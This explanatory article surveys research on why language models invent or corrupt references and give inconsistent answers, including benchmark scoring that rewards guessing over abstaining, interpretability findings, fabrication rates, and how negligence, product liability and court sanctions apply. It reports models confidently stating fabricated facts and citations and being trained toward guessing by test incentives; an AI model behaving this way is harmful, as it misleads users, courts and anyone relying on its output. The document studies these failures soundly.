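# How language models err differently from people: invented references, inconsistent answers and legal fault

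## How a language model answers, and what fault means in law

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, draft documents and find sources. Some of their output is plausible but false and is presented as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. When someone relies on a hallucination and this harms another person or wastes a court's time, the legal question is whether anyone was at fault.

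In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI and the paper's first author, finished it in 2001. GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None of the models searched the web, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

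The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but over three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Those models date from spring 2025, and hallucination rates have fallen a good deal since the early systems, but the next generation still hallucinated. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The models answered with a statistical method, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong. Nothing in the form of these answers shows that they are wrong, since a computer scientist could easily have written a thesis with any of the three as its title.

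### How a model produces an answer

Left to itself, a model does not look anything up. It builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (1,000 English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens). At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the reply so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of the separate steps:

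P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the upright bar means "given". In the birthday example, the reply has to start with a day, and "01", "03", "15" and many others each have some probability, so a different one can come out on each attempt. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Once "15" is chosen, the next steps add a month to go with it. The result has exactly the form that the question asked for, but no step compares it with a birth certificate.

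Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, in which no sentences are labeled true or false. The resulting base model continues text convincingly but is much less reliable on facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, typically through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also use this stage to reduce hallucinations. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026), post-training also makes models tend to agree with the user as a side effect, which is unhelpful when the user wants to know whether he is wrong.

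Most assistants today add retrieval, in which the software runs a search and gives the model the documents it finds, so the model doesn't have to answer from memory. Sharpton and colleagues argue that this moves the checking problem rather than removing it, because a model can misread a source it has been given.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for their bibliographic details. The models ran a web search for 97 percent of the entries, but only 50.9 percent of entries were fully correct. Most of the faults were gaps, which makes the result less serious than it sounds. Of all the details checked, 10.1 percent were missing and 1.8 percent were pure fabrication.

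A model can also decline to guess. An answer such as "I don't know" is an abstention, and it is what the birthday question invited. How much difference abstention makes is clear from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which compares two of the company's smaller models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
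| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The two models had nearly the same share of right answers, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A ranking based only on right answers would still put o4-mini ahead. This matters for legal fault because the developer's choice of what to reward partly determines how readily a model abstains.

### Three ways a citation goes wrong

References are useful for studying these errors because anyone can check them against a record. A reference to a scholarly work gives the author, title, year and venue (the journal or conference), and often the volume, issue number, pages and DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication online. A reference to a court case gives the names of the parties, the court, the year and where the decision appears.

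An invented reference cites a paper, book or court case that does not exist. One example is "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", a nonexistent work attributed to Kalai, a real person. The individual parts of an invented reference can look credible. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a study of four models, describes author lists that recombine plausible surnames from the right field, and well-known venues attached to titles that no index contains.

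A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets details wrong. For example, a model might cite Kalai's actual dissertation but add "Harvard, 2005". Rao and Callison-Burch found models naming *Physical Review A* for a paper that had appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, and citing the preprint of a paper that had a conference version. Some entries had a single error. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had given the record of a different paper.

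A miscitation is a correct reference to a real work that does not support the claim it accompanies. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into nine types. In one example, the source reports side effects in 30 percent of participants, but the citing sentence gives the figure as 50 percent. In another, the citing sentence extends a finding about Twitter to all social media. Someone has to read the source to find either mistake, because looking up the reference only confirms that it is correct.

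The distinction between invented and corrupted references is less clear than these definitions suggest, because models sometimes produce a title that nearly matches a real one. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) search for the closest real title and reject the reference unless the two titles score above 0.9 for similarity, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses a threshold of 0.85. *CiteAudit* (2026) also applies "hallucination" to real works cited with the wrong year or venue. Rates of "hallucinated citations" from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

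The kind of error matters to legal fault because some errors take more work to catch than others. A quick search usually exposes an invented reference, so a person who didn't search has little excuse. Catching a miscitation takes reading and judgment. Even Liu and colleagues' annotators, who worked from written definitions, did not always agree on the type of error.

### Inconsistency

The three birthdays were all false, but they also had a separate defect: they contradicted one another. Inconsistency means that a model reaches conclusions that differ in substance when someone repeats the identical question. Different wording does not count. (Nor do the three dissertation titles, which came from three different models.)

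Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how consistently a model answers the same legal question. They gave a model the same two-party dispute 20 times and recorded only which party it said should win. If 14 replies favour one side and 6 the other, the model's stability on that question is 14/20, or 70 percent. Differences in reasoning do not affect the score.

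Answers can be inconsistent without being bad. The researchers had a legal expert read pairs of replies in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The replies differed only in the weight given to each argument, on questions that had already divided panels of appeal judges.

A consistent answer can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times each, with some variation in how the request was set up. It gave the same answer all twelve times on 20 of the questions, but four of those answers were wrong, and a user who asked again would not have discovered the error.

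### Fault in law

Fault ordinarily means that somebody did something wrong. The law has narrower tests, and which one applies depends on what the person complaining wants. Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, its purposes are to compensate people for injuries, deter harmful conduct and punish it. The details vary between countries and between American states.

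The central tort here is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides it into duty, breach, causation and injury (which lawyers often call damage). The claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose the manager of an office building asks a chatbot how many people the lift can carry, and posts its answer on the wall. The number is a hallucination. The lift fails under a full load and a passenger breaks a leg.

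Duty is the easy part. Courts now read it broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and a building manager plainly owes that to the people in the lift. Breach is the finding of carelessness itself. Would a reasonably prudent manager have posted the figure without checking it against the manufacturer's plate? The test is objective, so it does not help the manager to say that he had no idea chatbots make things up, if a reasonable manager would have known. (What level of care courts should demand of the people who build AI systems is much more contested.)

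Causation has two parts. The passenger must show that the accident would not have happened without the manager's conduct, so the claim fails if a rusted cable would have snapped anyway. The harm must also be of a generally foreseeable kind. Finally, there must be actual damage. If the lift had held, the manager would have been careless but not liable.

Many complaints about false citations would have difficulty meeting the legal requirement of damage. A physical injury such as a broken leg qualifies, but purely financial loss often does not, and an invented reference rarely causes physical injury. Choi notes some important exceptions. The bar on financial loss does not apply to professional malpractice, so a client can sue a lawyer whose carelessness cost him money, and tort law recognises a few informational harms, such as defamation.

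Only people and organisations owe a duty of care, so a model cannot be negligent. In the lift example, the manager is the user, the person who relies on the model's output. The passenger might also ask whether the deployer, the firm that offers the model in a service, or the developer, the firm that made it, took reasonable care in designing, testing and maintaining the system.

Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. The standard example is product liability. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury.

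The outcome then depends almost entirely on the meaning of "defective". Under European Union law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. One wrong answer does not obviously make a chatbot defective, since the program may be running just as its developer built it. A court would have to decide how much error the public should expect from a chatbot.

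Strict liability in the United States is also less strict than it sounds, since Choi finds that notions of reasonableness now govern most product cases there. He adds that it is still unclear whether an AI system counts as a product when teams of people continuously manage it behind the scenes. The EU's revised product liability directive partly resolves this by including software.

When a court penalises a lawyer for a careless filing, the penalty depends on the lawyer's conduct, unlike damages, which go to a victim and depend on the victim's loss. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the same lawyer, or others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. The sanction can be a payment to the court, an order to do something, or in some cases a payment towards the other side's legal fees. In 1990, the UNC School of Government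 quoted a federal judge's view that the aim of an older version of the rule was deterrence and, if necessary, punishment, "rather than merely compensating the prevailing party".

A judge can sanction a lawyer for citing an invented case even if the other side spotted it quickly and lost nothing, whereas a negligence claim on the same facts would fail for lack of damage. Honest belief in the citation is a weak defence to sanctions, because the test is whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry before filing.

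Negligence and the duty of inquiry both depend on what a careful person would have noticed and checked, which in turn depends on what mistakes usually look like. People put the wrong year in a reference, or copy a citation from someone else without opening the original. Xu and colleagues attribute such errors mostly to carelessness, and a careless person often leaves other signs of it, such as a half-finished entry or a vague answer when questioned. A language model produces an invented reference by the same process and in the same confident style as a correct one, and it may produce a different one if asked again. The law of fault developed around human mistakes. If a machine's mistakes have different causes and signs, what counts as carelessness in relying on the machine, or in building it and offering it to others?

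## Why a model produces references that do not exist

Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues have proved that a model trained on entirely accurate text would still produce falsehoods, and they argue that the way developers score models afterwards rewards guessing. They posted a first version of the argument in September 2025 and published a revised one in *Nature* in April 2026. The theory fits invented references less well than wrong birthdays, which is one reason to study how models work internally as well.

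### Errors from accurate text

A model could easily avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything or reciting passages from an accurate library. Pretraining doesn't produce such models because it rewards a model for matching the whole range of text that people write, including sentences that are not in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does this well has to make some errors.

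Their argument compares producing statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, and call the true ones valid and the false ones errors. Then set a yes-or-no test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, count the model as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, and as answering "error" otherwise. Then:

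error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of its test answers that are wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because every person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. If δ is also small, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

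The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the test, so each one has a weight of only 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must have given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces the falsehood more than twice as often as the test contains it. The model can also fail by rejecting true statements. The bound then depends on calibration, because a calibrated model's output has about the same share below the threshold as the training text does. True statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has such a low probability, and falsehoods must make up the rest of that share.

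A weather forecaster is calibrated, in the modest sense used here, if her average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. For a language model, δ is the gap between the share of the training text that the model rates above the threshold and the share of its own output that it rates above the threshold. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because while a gap remains, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

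The number of errors to expect then depends on how hard the test is. Spelling follows patterns, so models learn it and rarely misspell. Counting letters also follows a pattern, but some models represent text in a way that hides it. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, probably because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. Birthdays have no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare learning them to labelling photographs of pets by date of birth, which no program could learn to do, even though one could learn to label the animals as cats or dogs.

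### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the theory gives a number based on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. Turing's method puts the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species at about 20 percent, the share of one-offs in the sample.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. The singleton rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. If it is 0.20, about a fifth of new questions will concern facts the model has never seen.

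Kalai and colleagues prove that the model can only guess on those questions. Nothing in training depends on the answer to a question that the training data never answers, so we can imagine that someone draws the answer at random after training has finished. No model could have prepared for that draw, so on unseen facts a model can do no better than chance on the yes-or-no test. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the weight of the unseen facts, and doubling this bound gives back sr.

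The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. It is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in *Nature*, with the same terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and sr is the singleton rate. min|E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question with the fewest, and the 2 above it counts the valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". N is the number of training examples and ln N is its natural logarithm. The fraction containing N allows for chance in which facts the training data included. As before, δ is the calibration gap.

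Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong answers per question, 100 million training examples and a perfectly calibrated model:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| sr | 0.2000 |
| 2/364 | 0.0055 |
| (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 | 0.0146 |
| δ | 0 |
| Lowest possible error rate | about 0.18 |

The bound is weaker with less data. With one million examples, the allowance for luck grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate falls to about 0.08. With 10,000 examples, the allowance exceeds sr, and the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

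For large N the bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple procedure that memorises every answer in the training data. For the remaining questions, it abstains at the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. This procedure is perfectly calibrated, and in the example above its error rate would be at most about 0.20.

This argument assumes a simplified world where the training text consists of questions and answers, each fact has one fixed wording, and correct answers are random. Real text is less uniform and also contains errors. The researchers expect these complications to raise the error rate, and they report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. The link also matches the everyday experience that models rarely get a country's capital wrong,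 since the training text repeats it many times.

### Is an obscure paper like a birthday?

A paper's title partly follows from its topic, but the authors' surnames, their order, the year and the page numbers do not. If the training text mentions the paper once, the model has had one chance to learn them. A reference also has far more possible wrong answers than the 364 for a birthday, because almost any set of plausible surnames could go with almost any plausible title.

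But in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues point out that the singleton rate does not fully explain invented references. People publish to make their work known, so a typical paper turns up on its authors' web pages, in their CVs, on publication servers and in other people's references. Publications should therefore have a low singleton rate, which makes the theorem's minimum error rate low too. Yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This does not contradict the theorem, since it sets no maximum, but something else must be adding errors.

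One possible explanation is that the model itself stores references poorly. An older kind of language model, the trigram model, shows how this can happen. It predicts each word from the previous two, so at the end of "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no access to "She" and no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A modern network can use much more of the preceding text, but it is still less reliable than a database for looking up exact titles.

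Both causes may apply to a little-known work, since there are few mentions to learn from and the network stores them imprecisely. Only the second applies to a well-known work. The first cause is supported by a proof, while the second is so far a plausible suggestion. The paper does not measure how much each contributes.

The wording of the request also matters. Someone who asks for five papers on a narrow subject assumes that five exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the effect of such assumptions in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, including "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked language models about these and counted any reply that supplied information as a hallucination.

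When asked whether an invented term existed, six widely used open models wrongly said it did in 16.2 percent of cases. When asked what such a term meant, they hallucinated in 33.4 percent. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was tested on a sample of the terms and scored 6.3 percent and 41.6 percent. A model can thus have enough information to reject a term and still define it when the user assumes it exists. Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) invented a meaning for 51 percent of the terms, compared with 26 percent for the version with 8 billion.

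Jung and Gonen found that a model's rate of abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with its rate on rare real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.306 with its rate on common ones. A model therefore probably responds to a request about a real but barely documented paper much as it would to a request about a paper that nobody wrote. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, concludes that invented citations seem to be "induced, not intrinsic".

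### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Post-training is supposed to make a base model answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and it partly succeeds. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while an abstention earns zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Students face the same incentive in exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers, and some of them bluff, but they also learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences.

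The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations earns 5 or 6. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, their methods and the version they release, so tests that favor guessing can indirectly lead to models that guess.

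They also reran the comparison between OpenAI's two smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Again, o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini, 20.6 percent to 16.0. The researchers then added an instruction to make a best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini now led by 21.8 percent to 20.2, so it had trailed earlier because it held back guesses rather than because it lacked knowledge.

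Their remedy is to take points away for errors and to tell the model in the question how many. The instruction names a confidence level t and says to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points and should answer. One that is 70 percent sure can expect 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 and should abstain. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

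India's engineering entrance exam penalises wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Earlier hallucination tests did too, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and want this done in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Otherwise the many tests that reward guessing will continue to outweigh a few specialised hallucination tests.

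The *Nature* paper adds an experiment with four models that were at or near the frontier when the researchers ran it in February 2026. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and then abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The question was whether a developer who looks only at the score would want to adopt it. Each cell below gives the average score without the method and then with it:

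| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the method lowers every model's score because some of the answers it discards were right. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would drop it, even though it reduces errors. When the question states how answers will be scored, the method helps every model. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which makes the method look slightly better than it is in the middle column.

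The models were also badly overconfident. With penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the method, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough.

This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages at least one useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that scoring is why hallucinations persist, because the researchers did not train a model under the new rules to see whether it hallucinated less. They also concede that ordinary tests have the advantage of resembling ordinary use. People who ask a chatbot for sources rarely say how sure it should be.

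### What happens inside the model

A scoring rule can explain why models guess too often, but not why the same model invents a paper for one author and declines to name one for another. Researchers who trace the computations inside a network have partly explained this difference.

In March 2025 researchers broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a particular person or a sport. They then traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another. One group of features pushes the model towards apologising and stating that it can't answer. These "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question.

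Familiar names suppress the model's default "can't answer" features. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer, because nothing it had learned about that name suppressed the default. When asked about Michael Jordan, it said basketball, because features for a known person had inhibited the "can't answer" group. The researchers then artificially activated the known-person features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The reverse experiment worked less well. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

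The researchers found that the same circuit was involved in a false citation. When they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known, the model responded that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-person features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

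This is strictly a corrupted reference, since the paper exists, but the same failure can occur when no such paper exists. The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model can recall a particular work. Once the circuit allows an answer, the model produces the most plausible title available, whether or not a paper with that title exists.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 3,000 questions from three collections. One contains questions to which nobody has a definite answer, and the other two include questions whose accompanying text lacks the information needed. Just before a model began each response, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely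 word to begin an abstention. The higher score matched what the model went on to do in 97.6 percent of cases.

This difference also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, about 81 percent of the time on average. Even so, the models leaned towards answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

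To find out why, the researchers looked for the parts of each network that drive the choice, and found that a small set (a median of 5.2 percent of the components) largely determines it. A network processes its input in successive layers. The parts that push towards answering tend to be in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the push towards answering that has built up. Multiplying the output of the answering parts by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by as much as a thousand still left many unsupported answers.

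Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the same components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent of answerable questions. The models therefore contained usable information about what they could not answer but did not use it. The study covers questions that have no answer in the material, but not wrong answers to questions that do have one, which include reference errors such as naming the wrong author for a real paper.

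In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is the default and familiarity removes it, whereas in the ten open models the push towards answering builds up first and refusal comes as a late correction. The models and the questions differ, so both accounts may be right about what they examined, but it is too early to say that language models in general work in either way.

A model pushed towards refusal may begin to refuse and then answer anyway. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a direction in the internal state of two very small models that controls whether a reply opens as a refusal. A single push along this direction made every wrong answer begin with words typical of a refusal. On one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, and the rest returned to giving an answer. A push the opposite way turned most refusals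 into false answers but left correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction controls how the model opens its reply rather than what it has learned.

Kazei's questions also show that a model's refusals can depend on superficial cues. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind named a year. Kazei also wrote 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968. Qwen refused none of these and got about two thirds wrong. A question about an obscure old paper likewise has no recent date to trigger a refusal in this sort of model. However, the models he tested have only 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind commercial assistants.

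The kind of fact matters too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, start from the observation that a model represents each thing as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one fixed formula comes close to turning the numbers for the subject into the numbers for the answer:

answer ≈ W × subject + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both stay the same for every subject. A relation that fits this formula well, such as the one between landmarks and their countries, is called linear. The relation between companies and their chief executives fits less well. The researchers suspected that a linear relation makes hallucination easy, because the formula gives a plausible answer for any subject, even one that does not exist.

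Lu and colleagues wrote 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations and put them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The more linear the relation, the more often the models answered when they should have declined, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One answer placed the fictitious "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. For two larger models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.58. The correlations cover only 15 relations, and the researchers did not alter the formula inside a model to see whether hallucinations changed, so it remains a hypothesis that linearity causes them.

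They also looked at wrong answers about real subjects. When the relation was strongly linear, the wrong answer tended to be a real thing of the right type, such as the wrong country. When it was weakly linear, models more often made up a name. A reference may involve both kinds of relation. A paper's field predicts its journal fairly well, but almost nothing predicts its authors, which would explain why invented references mix real venues with fictitious author lists. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

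*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had several models generate references on 50 topics in 8 citation styles, and compared each bibliographic field, such as author or title, with the records of OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work. It traced the errors to neurons (single units in the network) that are specific to each field. Amplifying these neurons increased fabrication, and suppressing them partly reduced it. The fields go wrong in different ways, which supports the idea that an invented reference is several guesses joined together rather than one false memory.

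### Whether invention is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", so the theorem does not prove that chatbots will never stop hallucinating, as headlines have often claimed. The bound depends on calibration, which pretraining produces and later training can undo. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a stored list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

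The formula leads to the same conclusion. In the worked example, err had to be at least 0.18 when δ was zero. If err is zero instead, δ must be at least 0.18. A model can avoid errors entirely if its output no longer mirrors the training text. This is no loss in an assistant, because users don't want it to supply birthdays as freely as the internet does.

The main drawback of reducing these errors is that the model becomes less useful. GPT-5-mini kept its errors down by leaving 63 percent of SimpleQA's questions unanswered. Other theorists have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model that cites only the most famous papers would seldom invent one, but would be little help to someone researching a narrow question. A model can also make false statements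 while declining to answer. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17 percent contained some other false statement.

A model also does not need to know much to recognise its limits. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows some Māori has to determine how confident to be in its answer. The Karpathy error is an example of the second case.

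A model can also avoid guessing by looking things up, which works better for references than for birthdays. Many people's birthdays appear in no public record, so even a perfect search would leave a model to guess or abstain. A published paper or reported judgment usually has an entry in some index, so a system can search for each reference before the user sees it and remove any it cannot find. The system must remove unverified references as a rule, because a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better on most benchmarks by guessing. This rule would occasionally delete a genuine work that the index lacks, and it would not catch a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain. But a developer or deployer willing to accept some gaps in the list of references could adopt it without any advance in the theory of language models.

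## How often references are invented, in tests and in published papers

Published figures for how often references don't exist range from 95 percent to about one in 24,000. The high figures come from tests in which researchers ask a model for references and look each one up. The low figures come from audits of published papers, whose authors could check their references before publication. Tests indicate what a user should expect from a model, while audits give some idea of how many invented references are missed by the people who were supposed to check them.

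### Tests of models working from memory

For an early study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18 percent. Both models are now outdated, but some later tests have found much higher rates.

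Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all of them released in 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Each request demanded 10, 20 or 30 references at once. The models returned 331,809 references that software could read, and 50.3 percent of them had a title that matched no real work. The rates for eight of the models were:

| Model | References that matched no real title |
|---|---|
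| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% |

Careless matching does not explain these numbers. The researchers rechecked 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

The way they asked probably explains more, since a model that could recall only eight papers on computer hardware would still have had to supply thirty. The request also included some example papers. Every reference Grok 4 Fast gave in the artificial intelligence category failed, mostly because it had pieced together titles from those examples. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of what happens when people write papers, which seems right.

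*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* audited ten commercial models across four academic fields. The models produced 69,557 references. The share classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, though more than half of the references classed this way probably exist.

The audit scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the nearest record in three scholarly databases. The title made up 60 percent of the score, and the author names and year 20 percent each. References scoring below 80 were counted as hallucinated, but 58.3 percent of them scored between 65 and 79. A separate model with web search checked 75 references from that group and found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the individual models' hallucination rates to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent, and the combined rate for all ten models from 42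 percent to 17 percent.

Only 6 percent of the failures, or about 2.5 percent of all the references, resembled nothing in the databases. Most of the rest look like corrupted versions of real references. The rate of invention is therefore two references in five or one in forty, depending on whether references that partly resemble a real paper count as invented.

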